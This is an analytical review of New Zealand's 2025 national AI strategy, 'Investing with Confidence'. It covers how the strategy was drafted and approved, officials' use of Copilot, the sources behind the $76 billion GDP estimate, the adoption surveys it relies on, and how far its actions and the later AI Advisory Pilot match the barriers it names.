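# New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy, "Investing with Confidence"

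## What the strategy is and how it was made

*New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with Confidence* is a short statement of government policy on how the country's businesses should use artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote it for Shane Reti, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, and published it on 8 July 2025. New Zealand had no national AI strategy before then. The policy favours adoption, which means using or adapting existing AI systems, and leaves building the largest models to overseas companies.

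### Legal standing, readers and contents

The strategy creates no law and no regulator. In a disclaimer on the inside cover of *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), MBIE describes the document as "a guide only" and no substitute for legislation or legal advice. Firms are not required to follow it and gain no legal protection by doing so. They are still bound by existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights.

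The strategy also brought no new money. MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the June 2025 Cabinet paper in which Reti asked ministers to approve the strategy, lists no legislative implications and no immediate financial ones. Related activity draws on existing budgets or on money that ministers approve separately. Because the strategy involved no legislation, a later government could drop it without going to Parliament. Before the November 2026 election, the Labour Party proposed a different approach, with an AI office and an online safety regulator, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

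In the strategy's closing paragraphs, MBIE promises businesses guidance and stable policy, presents New Zealand to international investors as a good place to develop and deploy AI, and tells researchers that their work adds to national prosperity. It makes no similar direct appeal to workers or consumers.

The strategy has eight parts in fewer than 20 pages. It opens with what AI is and why the government should encourage it, then reports how many New Zealand firms use AI and describes some that build products with it. The fourth part argues for adopting AI rather than building large models. The fifth part, the longest, lists four barriers to adoption and a government action for each. The remaining parts cover international cooperation and foreign investment, then the public research system, followed by a conclusion.

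Within two days, critics were disputing whether all this amounts to a strategy. *Govt's AI 'strategy' is nothing of the sort, says tech sector* (Mace, 2025) reported that leading figures in the technology sector found it short on specifics and measurable goals, and that one researcher and former policy adviser said it didn't deserve to be called a strategy. The complaint is fair if a strategy needs targets, dates and people answerable for them. Reti had described a more modest aim to Cabinet, which was to signal clearly, at home and abroad, that the government supports the uptake of AI.

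### What the strategy means by AI

The definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The strategy's condensed version defines AI as a machine's ability to draw inferences from its inputs and produce outputs that serve a stated or unstated goal. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt. The Cabinet paper has the fuller OECD text, which lists the outputs as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The longer version is the better one for a firm to use, because readers of the short one alone may think of chatbots, while the long one clearly covers software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates.

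Generative AI is the subset of AI that creates new content, such as text, images, video or music, from patterns in existing data. The strategy's headline estimate of $76 billion for the economy by 2038 covers only generative AI.

MBIE also refers to "foundational" models without defining them. These are usually called foundation models, and they are large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. The strategy gives two reasons for not building one in New Zealand: training often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and large technology companies control most of the data. A company that connects its own records to an American chatbot is adopting AI. Some local model-building still fits the policy. MBIE cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori charitable media organisation that created its own speech recognition model for te reo Māori, as an example of New Zealand innovation.

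### The 2024 decision, and why a strategy followed

The policy behind the strategy dates from June 2024, a year before the document was published. That month Judith Collins, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology and Minister for Digitising Government, took a proposal to Cabinet's economic policy committee. In MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Collins argued that businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not know what regulation was coming, and that rules written around predicted uses or speculative harms could be too broad and hurt productivity.

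On 26 June 2024 the committee agreed to regulate AI in proportion to risk, and to rely on existing mechanisms rather than a standalone AI Act. The minute that MBIE published with *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the committee also agreed to promote the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding set of values and policy recommendations, and to encourage government agencies to adopt AI while managing the risks. Ministers wanted a work programme across portfolios by September.

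The Privacy Commissioner accepted that New Zealand did not yet need an AI law but warned that the programme would take too long. Organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance, which the Commissioner believed was driving public concern. The committee noted the warning. MBIE published its guidance for businesses a year later, with the strategy.

Collins had asked MBIE for an "AI Roadmap" to support private firms and focus government efforts on a few areas such as health, which did not require a national strategy. Reti's case for a strategy in 2025 relied heavily on how New Zealand looked from abroad. New Zealand was the only OECD country without one, and it did poorly on international AI rankings, many of which check whether a country has a strategy. The Cabinet paper says under the heading "Communications" that a public position matters for overseas rankings and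 for attracting foreign capital.

Reti also had domestic reasons, including hesitant small businesses and low public trust in AI. He wrote in the paper that the guidance for businesses would be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important". For a manager who wants instructions on buying or running an AI system, the guidance is the better starting point.

### Consultation, redrafting and approval

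Reti lost the health portfolio in January 2025 and took on science, innovation and technology, as reported in 1News' *Shane Reti out as Health Minister as PM makes major cabinet reshuffle* (2025). Officials did most of the drafting between February and June. In April they shared a draft with selected outside groups: universities, the state-owned Crown Research Institutes, industry and peak bodies. More than 40 government agencies also gave input.

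Nearly everyone consulted wanted a strategy. Reti told Cabinet that many also called for more direct government intervention, through more intensive policy work and investment in national capabilities and infrastructure. More detail survives in summaries that MBIE later made with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to one, released by MBIE (2025), respondents found the draft cautious and lacking in ambition. They proposed a Minister for AI, a Māori AI governance board, regional innovation hubs, fellowships to keep talent in the country, and substantial spending on data infrastructure and energy. None of these proposals is in the published strategy. Another summary from MBIE (2025), which seems to cover mainly government agencies, records requests for clear objectives, measurable outcomes and safeguards against harm.

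Reti answered that businesses are best placed to decide how to use AI. A single firm can do little about a national shortage of specialists or computing infrastructure, so his answer addresses the respondents' point less well than it would address a call for officials to choose firms' software. In a comment printed in the Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner supported the ambition but objected that the strategy and its work programme "miss the chance to fully consider risks, concerns, and barriers to uptake". The Commissioner suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step.

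MBIE's April draft followed the five OECD policy recommendations, with extra sections on public services and healthcare and a timetable of actions running past 2027. The May 2025 draft, *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, whose cover is dated June 2025, was in some ways firmer. It named the agency responsible for most of the actions, added indicators of success and included a commitment to refresh the actions in 2026. It also had pages on computing power, data centres and national security. The published strategy drops the timetable, the indicators and those pages. It shrinks the public service section to a case study and arranges its main actions around barriers to adoption.

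Cabinet approved the strategy on 30 June 2025, the last day of the quarter in which the coalition had promised to publish one. The minute that MBIE published with *Going for Growth* (2025) authorises Reti to make only "further, minor amendments". The Cabinet paper describes a strategy framed around the five OECD recommendations, and its appendix has a title close to that of the May draft. But the strategy published eight days after Cabinet's approval had a new title and structure. MBIE released the Cabinet paper without the attached strategy, so the public record does not show whether ministers had already seen the new version or whether Reti's office treated the rewrite as minor.

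One substantive change is visible between the Cabinet minute and the published strategy. Cabinet agreed that the strategy would commit New Zealand to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". The published strategy commits to a light-touch approach but omits the comparison.

### Two portfolios

Collins ran AI policy for both the economy and the public service until January 2025, when the work was split between two ministers. Reti's portfolio covered AI in the wider economy, so the strategy is mainly about private firms. Collins kept Digitising Government, which covers AI inside ministries and agencies. The official in charge there is the Government Chief Digital Officer. The law firm Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy* reports that this officer issued updated guidance on generative AI for public servants in February 2025 and appointed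 an expert advisory panel on 30 June.

In the strategy, the government says it will lead by example. But in April 2026, the Public Service Commission's *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* described the public service's uptake of new technology as slow and uncoordinated, with AI a major case.

Both ministers have since resigned, effective 7 April 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Resignation of Ministers* (2026). Penny Simmonds, the vocational education minister, replaced Reti in science, innovation and technology, according to Times Higher Education's *NZ research funding reallocated towards advanced technologies*. The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointment of Ministers* (2026) records that Paul Goldsmith took over a combined Public Service and Digitising Government portfolio.

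Goldsmith then lost his place in Parliament in the November 2026 election. Erica Stanford takes the public service and digitising government portfolios as acting minister from 9 December, according to Oliver's *Luxon appoints Luxon as caretaker finance minister (among other appointments)* (2026). Simmonds is not among the departing ministers, and the science, innovation and technology portfolio did not change hands. Acting ministers cannot introduce new policy or change existing policy. 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying the acting appointments last until a new government takes office. Any decision to revise or replace the strategy will probably wait until then.

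### How officials used AI to write it

MBIE discloses in three places that AI helped to produce the strategy, but the accounts differ in scope. The note on the inside cover mentions "some aspects of content ideation". Reti writes in the foreword that officials wrote the document with the assistance of AI to show that the government would "walk the talk". The fullest account is a case study in the fifth part, where MBIE says that officials used AI to review literature and survey findings, to consider international practice and, while drafting, to generate ideas and improve readability. It says that officials reviewed and validated the results. None of the three accounts names a tool or identifies a passage that AI helped to write.

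In July 2025 Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, used the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law, to request the strategy's drafts and a clearer explanation of how AI had helped to write the final text. Lensen also criticised the strategy publicly, writing in *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* that it offered little to reassure New Zealanders who worry about AI.

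MBIE (2025) named Copilot in its reply of 5 September. Staff working on the strategy got licences around May 2025, and managers encouraged them to use it straight away for much more than "content ideation": comparing documents, generating ideas and images, summarising content, rewriting passages and clarifying citations.

By May, officials had already written a full draft and consulted on it, so licensed Copilot came late for the research that the case study describes, and the reply does not explain this. Some staff may have had Copilot sooner. MBIE's *Use of artificial intelligence relating to the South Island portfolio*, a briefing written while the policy team was still scoping the strategy, mentions a small trial within the ministry. The May draft has a heading for a "Note on AI use" with nothing under it. MBIE has not explained which facts, citations or sentences came through an AI system,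 so a reader cannot tell from the disclosures which parts to check.

MBIE declined to release all its correspondence about the strategy, citing the volume, and sent a summary of the feedback instead. On 9 September, Lensen wrote again to ask whether AI had written that summary and, if so, to see the chat. Simon Rae, who manages MBIE's Digital Futures Policy team, replied on 31 October that staff had used Copilot to help summarise the key themes and had checked the inputs and results against the raw data (Rae, 2025). Rae attached the chat records.

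The two chats that contain the feedback summaries date from 20 August 2025, six weeks after the strategy was published. In each, an official selected part of a document and asked Copilot for a high-level summary with the agency names removed. The chats show Copilot condensing the feedback for Lensen's request, so they are not evidence that an AI system filtered the consultation before officials revised the strategy. Outsiders therefore have to judge much of the consultation from a summary that an AI system helped to write and that only MBIE can check against the originals.

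Pennington (2026) reports in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE abandoned work on an internal AI policy in March 2026 without telling the staff who had raised concerns about governance, risk assessment and Māori data sovereignty, the claim that Māori should control data from or about Māori. In the same month, the ministry received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes" and began trialling AI to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public.

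## Checking the economic case for adopting AI

### Why adopt and not build

MBIE's economic argument for adoption is mostly about scale. It cites training costs and large technology companies' control of data, along with economies of scale and network effects that favour big economies and big firms. New Zealand businesses can use the models those firms build without paying the full cost of development. They can also start now, without waiting for a local industry to mature, and focus on products where local knowledge counts. MBIE suggests farming and health, with examples including Halter, which combines AI with wearable devices for cattle, and Toku, whose software looks for signs of heart and kidney disease in eye scans.

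Research on the AI market supports this argument. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, describes work that treats leading models as natural monopolies. A developer pays a very large fixed cost for computing, data and specialist staff, then serves each extra customer cheaply. A New Zealand developer would face the same kind of fixed cost but have a home market of only about five million people.

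The policy leaves room for domestic research, specialised products, new applications and local models like Te Hiku Media's. Firms can claim a 15% tax credit on eligible research and development. Firms with approved projects have spent an estimated $611 million in total on AI-related work since 2019, and the credit would come to about $92 million if all of that spending qualified. A new public research organisation for advanced technology will also cover AI, although the first $71 million goes to a platform for cryogenics, superconductors, magnets and processed materials.

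### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The economics that make building AI unattractive also make adopters vulnerable. If a few overseas companies control the best models, they can raise prices or change their terms, and their customers may have few alternatives. Le Quesne and colleagues report warnings that model developers may extend their power into the markets for products built on their models, where MBIE hopes New Zealand firms will do well. *Accelerating Aotearoa businesses one technology generation forward* (2024), by the telecommunications company Spark and the consultancy New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER), called for a national strategy that would keep the country "a creator of AI, not only a consumer or net importer of it".

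MBIE answers the objection in one sentence at the end of its section on international cooperation, saying that its initiatives will build domestic capability "rather than creating dependency". The initiatives are a $12 million health research programme with Singapore, a turn chairing the Digital Nations network, a new agency to attract foreign investors, faster investment approvals and a simpler investor visa. These may bring in capital and research partners, but they don't help a firm whose AI supplier doubles its prices.

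Building a foundation model in New Zealand would be an expensive way to reduce dependence on foreign AI suppliers. Firms could protect themselves more cheaply by keeping their data portable, contracting with more than one supplier, or running openly released models on local machines. MBIE discusses none of these cheaper options in the strategy.

Tavares (2026), in *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge*, a staff paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also expects AI to reach New Zealand largely through imported hardware, software and cloud services. If so, adoption is the realistic course. But Tavares identifies low spending on research and development as the country's main structural weakness, because it could stop firms from moving beyond existing tools to ones adapted to local needs. The niche products in MBIE's argument depend on firms making that move.

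### Where the $76 billion comes from

In the foreword, Reti writes that generative AI alone could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, "or over 15% of our GDP", and attributes this to industry research. The source is *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024), by Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture, which did the analysis. The $76 billion is the gain in 2038 alone, when GDP would otherwise be a forecast $495 billion.

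The foreword doesn't specify which year's GDP it uses as the baseline. If $76 billion is 15% of GDP, then GDP is about $507 billion, but New Zealand's economy was only somewhat above $400 billion a year when the strategy came out. "Our GDP" therefore has to mean the 2038 forecast, which is $495 billion in 2023 dollars. The gain is 15.4% of that forecast.

Accenture broke 400 occupations into more than 19,000 tasks, using a United States government database of what workers do. It judged that generative AI could help workers with 24% of the tasks and automate another 14%, and it estimated the time saved from published experiments. It then simulated workers moving from shrinking occupations into ones that needed similar skills. Accenture treated the change in the wage bill as the gain in productivity, and phased that gain into a standard GDP forecast along an S-shaped curve to represent gradual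 adoption.

The estimate depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. In the central case, which produces the $76 billion, full adoption takes 15 years and everyone who loses a job finds another, though sometimes a worse one. In the upside case, worth $102 billion, adoption takes ten years and workers move into better jobs. In the low case, worth $39 billion, adoption takes five years, but firms use AI only to automate and some workers are left unemployed.

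Several assumptions change between the cases, so the speed of adoption alone does not explain the low figure. But Microsoft and Accenture warn that rapid adoption aimed only at cutting costs would keep the benefits near the bottom of the range. The strategy urges New Zealand "to get moving on AI" but omits both the range and the warning.

Accenture's published method also does not subtract what firms would pay for licences, training and reorganisation. Fees to overseas suppliers matter here because spending on imports does not add to GDP.

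Microsoft had a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells AI software and cloud computing, and the report lists onshore data centres among the conditions for success. Microsoft's *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand’s productivity* (2024), the press release for the report, promoted the cloud region it was about to open in New Zealand. The release's title also misstates the result. In the model, the rate of productivity growth roughly doubles, and productivity ends up 15.5% higher.

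Sorenson later repeated the annual claim on Microsoft's behalf in *Unlocking New Zealand's $3.4 billion AI advantage*, but put the top of the range at $108 billion. The $3.4 billion in the title is a separate, narrower projection for 2035 that covers AI applications and data centres, so it does not replace the $76 billion figure.

### The Cabinet paper's version and the 275 hours

In the Cabinet paper, MBIE made a slightly different claim to ministers, that generative AI could add "up to $75 billion" by 2038. This wording presents the middle of Accenture's range as the maximum. The paper stated the percentage more clearly than the strategy, as a 15% increase over baseline forecasts, and said that AI could free up 275 hours per worker each year.

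A full-time employee on 40 hours a week works about 1,820 hours a year, after four weeks' leave and 12 public holidays. The saving would therefore be 15% of working time, or about an hour and 12 minutes a day, though Microsoft and Accenture describe it as an hour a day.

That 15% is almost the same as the modelled gain in productivity. Accenture's figures for individual occupations show a similar proportion, with 327 hours saved matched to a 19% gain and 157 hours to a 9% gain. In effect, the model assumes that workers turn nearly all the time they save into extra output. But some of that time will go on checking the AI's work, and some firms will have no demand for the extra output.

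Managers' reports suggest that gains of this size are possible but far from universal. The IT services company Datacom (2025) surveyed 200 senior leaders. Among organisations that reported a positive effect from AI, 20% put the time saved or extra output at 25% or more, and another 28% put it between 10% and 25%. A further 35% reported only minor improvements. Accenture's estimate could also be too low, because AI systems can do much more than they could when Accenture assessed the tasks in 2024.

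### Other estimates

The May 2025 draft cited two other pieces of economic work alongside the $76 billion figure, and the published strategy dropped both. One was the NZIER and Spark estimate, which MBIE quoted as GDP growth of 1.15% to 2.08% a year from a 20% increase in the use of advanced digital technologies. That category includes robotics, 3D printing, data analytics and internet-connected devices as well as AI, so the estimate cannot confirm a figure for generative AI.

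The GDP gain of 1.15% to 2.08% "per annum" is also hard to interpret. It probably does not mean extra growth that compounds each year, because GDP would then be 12% to 23% higher after a decade. That is far more than the increase in industry output that Spark and NZIER estimate, which is between $14.5 billion and $26 billion over ten years, or roughly $1.5 billion to $2.6 billion a year on average.

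The draft also said that Treasury analysis had found significant potential benefits. *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a Treasury analytical note by Mukherjee and Nicholls, gives a qualitative assessment that they call "a conversation starter", and it does not confirm a dollar figure.

In August 2026, Tavares independently estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points over the next decade and leave output 6% to 15% higher. The estimate uses a model of how firms divide tasks between workers and machines. Output rises by more than productivity because AI makes investment more profitable, so firms also add equipment and software.

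The low figure applies if firms have trouble raising capital, a long-standing problem in New Zealand. The high figure requires deeper capital markets and productivity gains for all workers, including those whose jobs have little exposure to AI. A 6% gain on Microsoft and Accenture's $495 billion baseline would be about $30 billion, so their central estimate is about as large, relative to GDP, as the IMF paper's most favourable case.

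Tavares's results are illustrative scenarios and also have weaknesses. The model assumes full employment, as Accenture's central case does, and treats New Zealand as a closed economy. Openness could help, since New Zealanders own shares in overseas technology companies through their retirement savings, but foreign owners of New Zealand businesses could take some of the gains abroad.

Estimates for other countries vary even more widely. Le Quesne and colleagues found forecasts ranging from small gains over a decade to explosive growth if AI automates research itself. They also found no clear AI-driven surge in productivity statistics as of early 2026. The $76 billion figure is best read as an optimistic scenario.

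### What the adoption surveys measure

MBIE uses three surveys to argue that large firms are taking up AI, that SMEs are falling behind, and that New Zealand trails comparable countries. The large-firm figures come from Datacom's *AI Attitudes in New Zealand* (2024). The local SME figure comes from NZIER's quarterly business survey, as reported in a Spark press release on Scoop, *68% Of New Zealand’s Small And Medium Businesses Have No Plans*. The comparison with Australia uses the Australian Government's *AI adoption tracker*.

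| Figure in the strategy | Who answered | What it measures | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% of larger New Zealand firms, up from 48% in 2023 | 200 senior leaders in organisations with at least 100 employees, July 2024 | Use of any form of AI | Datacom, which sells AI services |
| 68% of New Zealand SMEs | SMEs in NZIER's survey; Spark gave no sample size | No plans to evaluate or invest in AI | Spark, which was promoting its AI course |
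| 38% of Australian SMEs | Different SMEs each month | No plans to adopt AI | Australian Government |

Datacom's later releases give the 2024 result as 66%, as did the May 2025 draft. A one-point difference is negligible with 200 respondents, while the rise from 48% is too large to be sampling error alone. But "any form of AI" covers anything from a few staff using a chatbot to a company rebuilt around AI.

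The comparison with Australia is much weaker. iStart's *SMBs reticent on AI* reported that 38% of Australian SMEs had no plans to adopt AI and a separate 21% did not know how to use it. If NZIER's 68% includes owners who do not know how to use AI, the fairer Australian figure is 59%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to nine. Readers cannot tell whether it does, because Spark did not publish the question. The Australian results also vary a lot. The share of SMEs that did not intend to implement AI rose from 36% in May 2025 to 47% in June, but different firms answered each time.

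New Zealand's AI uptake appears stronger when measured by people rather than firms. Tavares cites estimates that about 40% of the working-age population used AI tools in 2025, towards the upper end of advanced economies. Those estimates rely on data from devices running Microsoft software and do not separate work from private use, but they are still a reason to doubt the strategy's broad statement that uptake "lags comparator countries".

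### Newer figures

The strategy cites the September 2024 figure from Spark, although MBIE was working on more recent research on SMEs when it published the strategy. For MBIE's *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* (2025), a research agency surveyed 500 firms in April 2025 and found that 94% knew of at least one AI tool. MBIE's *From daunting to doable*, a presentation of the research, reports that only half had tried a chatbot, the most widely used kind of tool.

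The best recent survey of firms of all sizes is MBIE's *Business Digital Capability* (2026). MBIE surveyed 2,508 owners and senior managers in October and November 2025, with a sample representative by industry, size and region. About half of their businesses used AI. The exact share is uncertain because a chart appears to show that 52% use no AI tools, while the text later gives 52% as the share that do.

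Software companies' surveys of SMEs also show growth, but their results differ widely. The accounting software company MYOB found 32% using AI in 2025, up from 17% (NZBusiness, 2025). Its competitor Xero found 61% using AI tools "proactively", according to *New Zealand SMEs embrace AI but want clearer rules* (Bacudo, 2026). Because the surveys are different, the gap between 32% and 61% does not measure a year's growth. *SMEs believe in AI, but don't trust themselves to use it* (Wright, 2026) reports that SME adoption in Australia was 44% in February 2026.

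Datacom (2026) reports that 91% of larger organisations now use AI in some form, up from 87% in 2025. Only 15% are scaling it across the organisation, and the share using it to transform core operations fell from 8% to 4%. A third say that returns have exceeded costs. Accenture's $76 billion figure depends on AI changing how people work throughout the economy, so these measures are more relevant to it than the 91% usage rate.

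Official statistics could have settled some of this. The May draft proposed tracking AI uptake through the Business Operations Survey, but Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, last ran that survey in 2023 and paused it for the next two years. Its planned 2026 successor includes questions on AI. The government expects it to measure use across a large, representative sample for the first time, according to Scoop's *Business AI Use Covered By New National Survey*.

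### Whether countries with strategies do better

MBIE justifies having a strategy by saying that countries with clear AI strategies and supportive policies "consistently outperform" those with fragmented or restrictive ones. It cites *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, a 2023 article by Denford, Dawson and Desouza for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington.

Cluster analysis groups things by similarity, so it can show which governments have made similar plans. A study would also need a measure of performance to show that one group outperforms another, and a comparison that controls for wealth, education and existing technology industries to show that the plans made the difference. MBIE names no measure and gives no figures, so the citation is weak support for such a strong claim.

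International AI rankings are also poor evidence because, as Reti told Cabinet, many of them give credit for having a strategy. New Zealand's own record doesn't fit the claim well. Tavares places the country in the world's top ten on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. IMF researchers developed the index in 2024, before New Zealand had a strategy.

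## Matching the actions to the barriers and checking delivery

The strategy could still be useful to firms if its actions remove what stops them from using AI. MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, the web version of the strategy's longest part, lists four barriers and pairs each with a government action.

### The four barriers

The first barrier is regulatory uncertainty. Some businesses hold back from AI because they don't know how existing law applies to it or what compliance rules are still to come. MBIE gives no figure for how many. Its matching action is a commitment to stable policy, under the light-touch approach that Cabinet had settled a year earlier. That should ease the worry about future rules, but it does much less to resolve questions about existing law, such as whether the Privacy Act allows a particular use of customer records. MBIE also says the government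 can update existing frameworks "as and when needed", so firms can't treat the rules as fixed. In a comment included in the Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner said they had not yet seen any analysis of where current regulation works well and where gaps in it drive public concern.

Under "perceived complexity, ethics, and risk", MBIE reports that businesses find AI technically difficult and worry about privacy, security and bias. It cites Datacom's 2024 survey but gives no numbers. The corresponding action is the business guidance, the closest of the four matches between action and barrier. The guidance addresses the concerns firms raised and also covers how existing law applies, which stable policy leaves open. A firm still needs someone with the time and knowledge to put the advice into practice.

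The third barrier is that people don't understand AI or see what they would gain from it. MBIE cites a 2024 survey by the research agency Verian in which 97% of workers had heard of AI but only 34% could clearly explain what it is. The survey covered workers, but MBIE's argument is mainly about the owners and managers of SMEs, who may understand what AI is and still not know whether it would pay in their own business. MBIE partly blames media coverage that dwells on dystopias, misuse and job losses.

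The action meant to address this barrier is publishing the strategy, and it is the weakest match. An owner who takes no interest in AI is unlikely to read a government strategy about it. One who does will find a national total of $76 billion and descriptions of companies that sell AI products, but a builder or a dentist can't work out a return on investment from either. The publicity may have done some good, but MBIE set no measure of awareness that could show it.

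MBIE's most specific evidence about firms is on the fourth barrier, a lack of skills. In Datacom's survey, 43% of non-users said a lack of expertise was their main reason for not adopting AI. But Datacom surveyed only 200 leaders, and about two-thirds of their organisations already used AI, so the 43% represents fewer than 30 people. All of them worked in organisations with at least 100 employees, so the figure is weak evidence about SMEs.

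MBIE describes shortages at several levels, from technical specialists to executives and ordinary staff, and its actions are just as varied. It points to existing university programmes, including a software engineering degree at Auckland and a master's degree in AI at Victoria in Wellington. It also lists Budget 2025 funding: $213 million for tuition and training subsidies, $64 million for science, technology, engineering, mathematics and other priority areas, and $111 million for enrolments and Youth Guarantee students, who are young people moving into higher study or work. None of this funding is specific to AI. Some of it will help train AI specialists, but MBIE doesn't estimate how much, and new degree students won't enter the workforce for years.

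The quicker measure is AI training for the people who already advise small firms. MBIE is helping Business Mentors New Zealand, a mentoring service, and the Regional Business Partner Network's growth advisors learn enough about AI to help their clients. Together the two organisations support more than 5,000 businesses a year. New Zealand has around 600,000 small businesses, according to MBIE's *AI-powered tools to support small business growth* (2026), so the advisers reach roughly one in 120 each year. MBIE's *Record high number of small businesses taking advantage of regional support* reports that the mentoring service will get an extra $350,000 a year for two years for mentoring in general, enough to support 750 more businesses annually.

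### How much was new

| Barrier | Evidence MBIE gives | Action | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | No figure | Commitment to stable policy | Under way since June 2024 |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Datacom's survey, with no figure quoted | Business guidance | New |
| Lack of understanding and perceived value | 97% of workers had heard of AI; 34% could explain it | Publishing the strategy | New |
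| Lack of skills | 43% of non-users gave lack of expertise as their main reason | University courses | Under way |
| | | Budget 2025 tuition funding | General |
| | | AI training for business mentors and advisors | New |

Two of the three new items are documents that MBIE published together, which helps explain why Reti could tell Cabinet that publication had no immediate financial implications.

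The research and investment measures were also mostly general or already running. MBIE's *Leveraging New Zealand's Science, Innovation and Technology System*, another part of the strategy, lists the Marsden Fund for investigator-led research, the Catalyst Fund for international collaboration and the tax credit for research and development. Of these, only the Catalyst Fund includes AI among its named priorities, of which there are six for 2024 to 2028. The new investment agency, the faster approvals and the simpler visa are for investors in any industry.

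The government is putting $71 million over seven years into a platform for magnets and materials, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Robinson Research Institute awarded $71 million to host advanced technology platform* (2025). The platform's work on superconductors could lead to portable MRI machines and smaller engines, but it is not AI spending and won't help a business such as an accountancy firm choose software.

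### The four indicators in the draft

In the May draft, whose cover is dated June 2025, MBIE sorted its actions into those already delivered, continuing, due by the end of 2026, and planned for 2027 onward. The published strategy omits all four of the draft's indicators of success, but they are still a fair test because officials chose them for this purpose.

| Indicator in the draft | Baseline | Latest value |
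|---|---|---|
| AI research under the R&D tax incentive | $611 million of estimated spending since 2019 | No later total appears to be public |
| Business use of AI in the official survey | None given | Awaiting the 2026 survey |
| Tertiary enrolments in fields relevant to AI | None given | No matching figure appears to be public |
| Rank on the Oxford Insights index | 40th of 188 countries | New method and 195 countries, so not comparable |

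The research baseline is not yet usable. The $611 million is a running total, so it can only rise, and annual figures are needed to see whether activity is speeding up. It is also an estimate of what firms will spend on approved projects, whereas the draft's indicator was the amount of tax incentive funding going to AI.

For business use, officials planned to rely on the Business Operations Survey to measure the share of firms using particular technologies, including AI, and the share whose technology had changed "to a major degree" in the past year. The second measure could count a firm that installed a new warehouse system with no AI in it. That survey is paused, and although surveys by MBIE and private companies show that use is growing, they can't replace a consistent official series. The draft also didn't specify which courses the enrolment indicator would count as directly relevant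 to AI.

The ranking is the only indicator with a clear starting point. The Cabinet paper reported that New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries on the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and 35th of 36 on Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy index. But the editions of the Oxford index behind the first rank measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The strategy mainly targets private firms, so it could have succeeded with them without changing that score much.

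Oxford Insights has since changed what its index measures. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on 69 indicators of how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, but because both the question and the method changed, it is hard to know how much of any country's movement is real. The new index also gives credit for a clear national policy vision, so publishing a strategy should raise New Zealand's score somewhat, even if no firm acts on it.

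None of the four indicators can yet show whether the strategy is working. None would have covered its effect on workers either, although the Cabinet paper says MBIE had agreed with Business New Zealand and the Council of Trade Unions to set up metrics for workforce trends.

The draft's timetable has proved more reliable than its indicators. The actions due by the end of 2026 included AI support for small businesses and a working research organisation for advanced technology, and the government delivered both that year. Because MBIE left out the dates, it lost the chance to show that it had met them.

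Other items became vaguer or disappeared. Officials had tentatively planned a review of copyright policy for AI from 2027, but the published text includes only a promise to monitor international developments. There is no sign of the refresh planned for 2026. AI Forum New Zealand, the industry's peak body, did update its own plan, which the draft had cited as a foundation. The updated *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* (2026) came out in May with new work on public trust and sustainability.

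### The AI Advisory Pilot

The main practical help for small firms, the AI Advisory Pilot, opened on 19 January 2026, six months after the strategy. It pays up to half the cost of getting expert advice on AI and acting on it. According to Scoop's *New Pilot Helps Small Businesses Harness AI*, a copy of the government's announcement, the pilot has an initial budget of $765,000 from MBIE's existing funding and will support at least 51 SMEs. Split among 51 firms, that is $15,000 each, the most any one firm can receive.

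According to Wright (2026), in *From hype to hands on*, the cap consists of up to $2,500 for a roadmap, which is a plan for where the business could use AI, and up to $12,500 for putting it in place. To get the full amount, a firm has to spend $30,000 and cover half of it itself. MBIE chose the advisers from providers that the Regional Business Partner Network had recommended, and Wright lists responsible AI practices and value for money among its criteria. According to business.govt.nz, the government's small business website, the pilot is open only to businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees and funds only the adoption of AI, not the development of AI products for sale.

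This advice addresses the third and fourth barriers better than anything in the strategy itself. An adviser can look at a company's invoices, bookings or stock and estimate what AI would save, which MBIE said owners couldn't see. The adviser also supplies expertise that the company lacks. Cost may still put off the smallest businesses.

Demand was strong enough for the government to expand the pilot twice. MBIE's *More practical AI support for small businesses* (2026) announced in May that the pilot would take up to 150 firms, with wider eligibility and an end date of 31 January 2027. By September about 150 had joined. New Zealand Government's *Government extends AI support for small businesses* (2026) announced another 120 places and a new end date of 30 June 2027. Neither announcement includes a new budget. Funding all 270 firms at the maximum would cost $4.05 million and reach about one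 in 2,200 of the country's small businesses.

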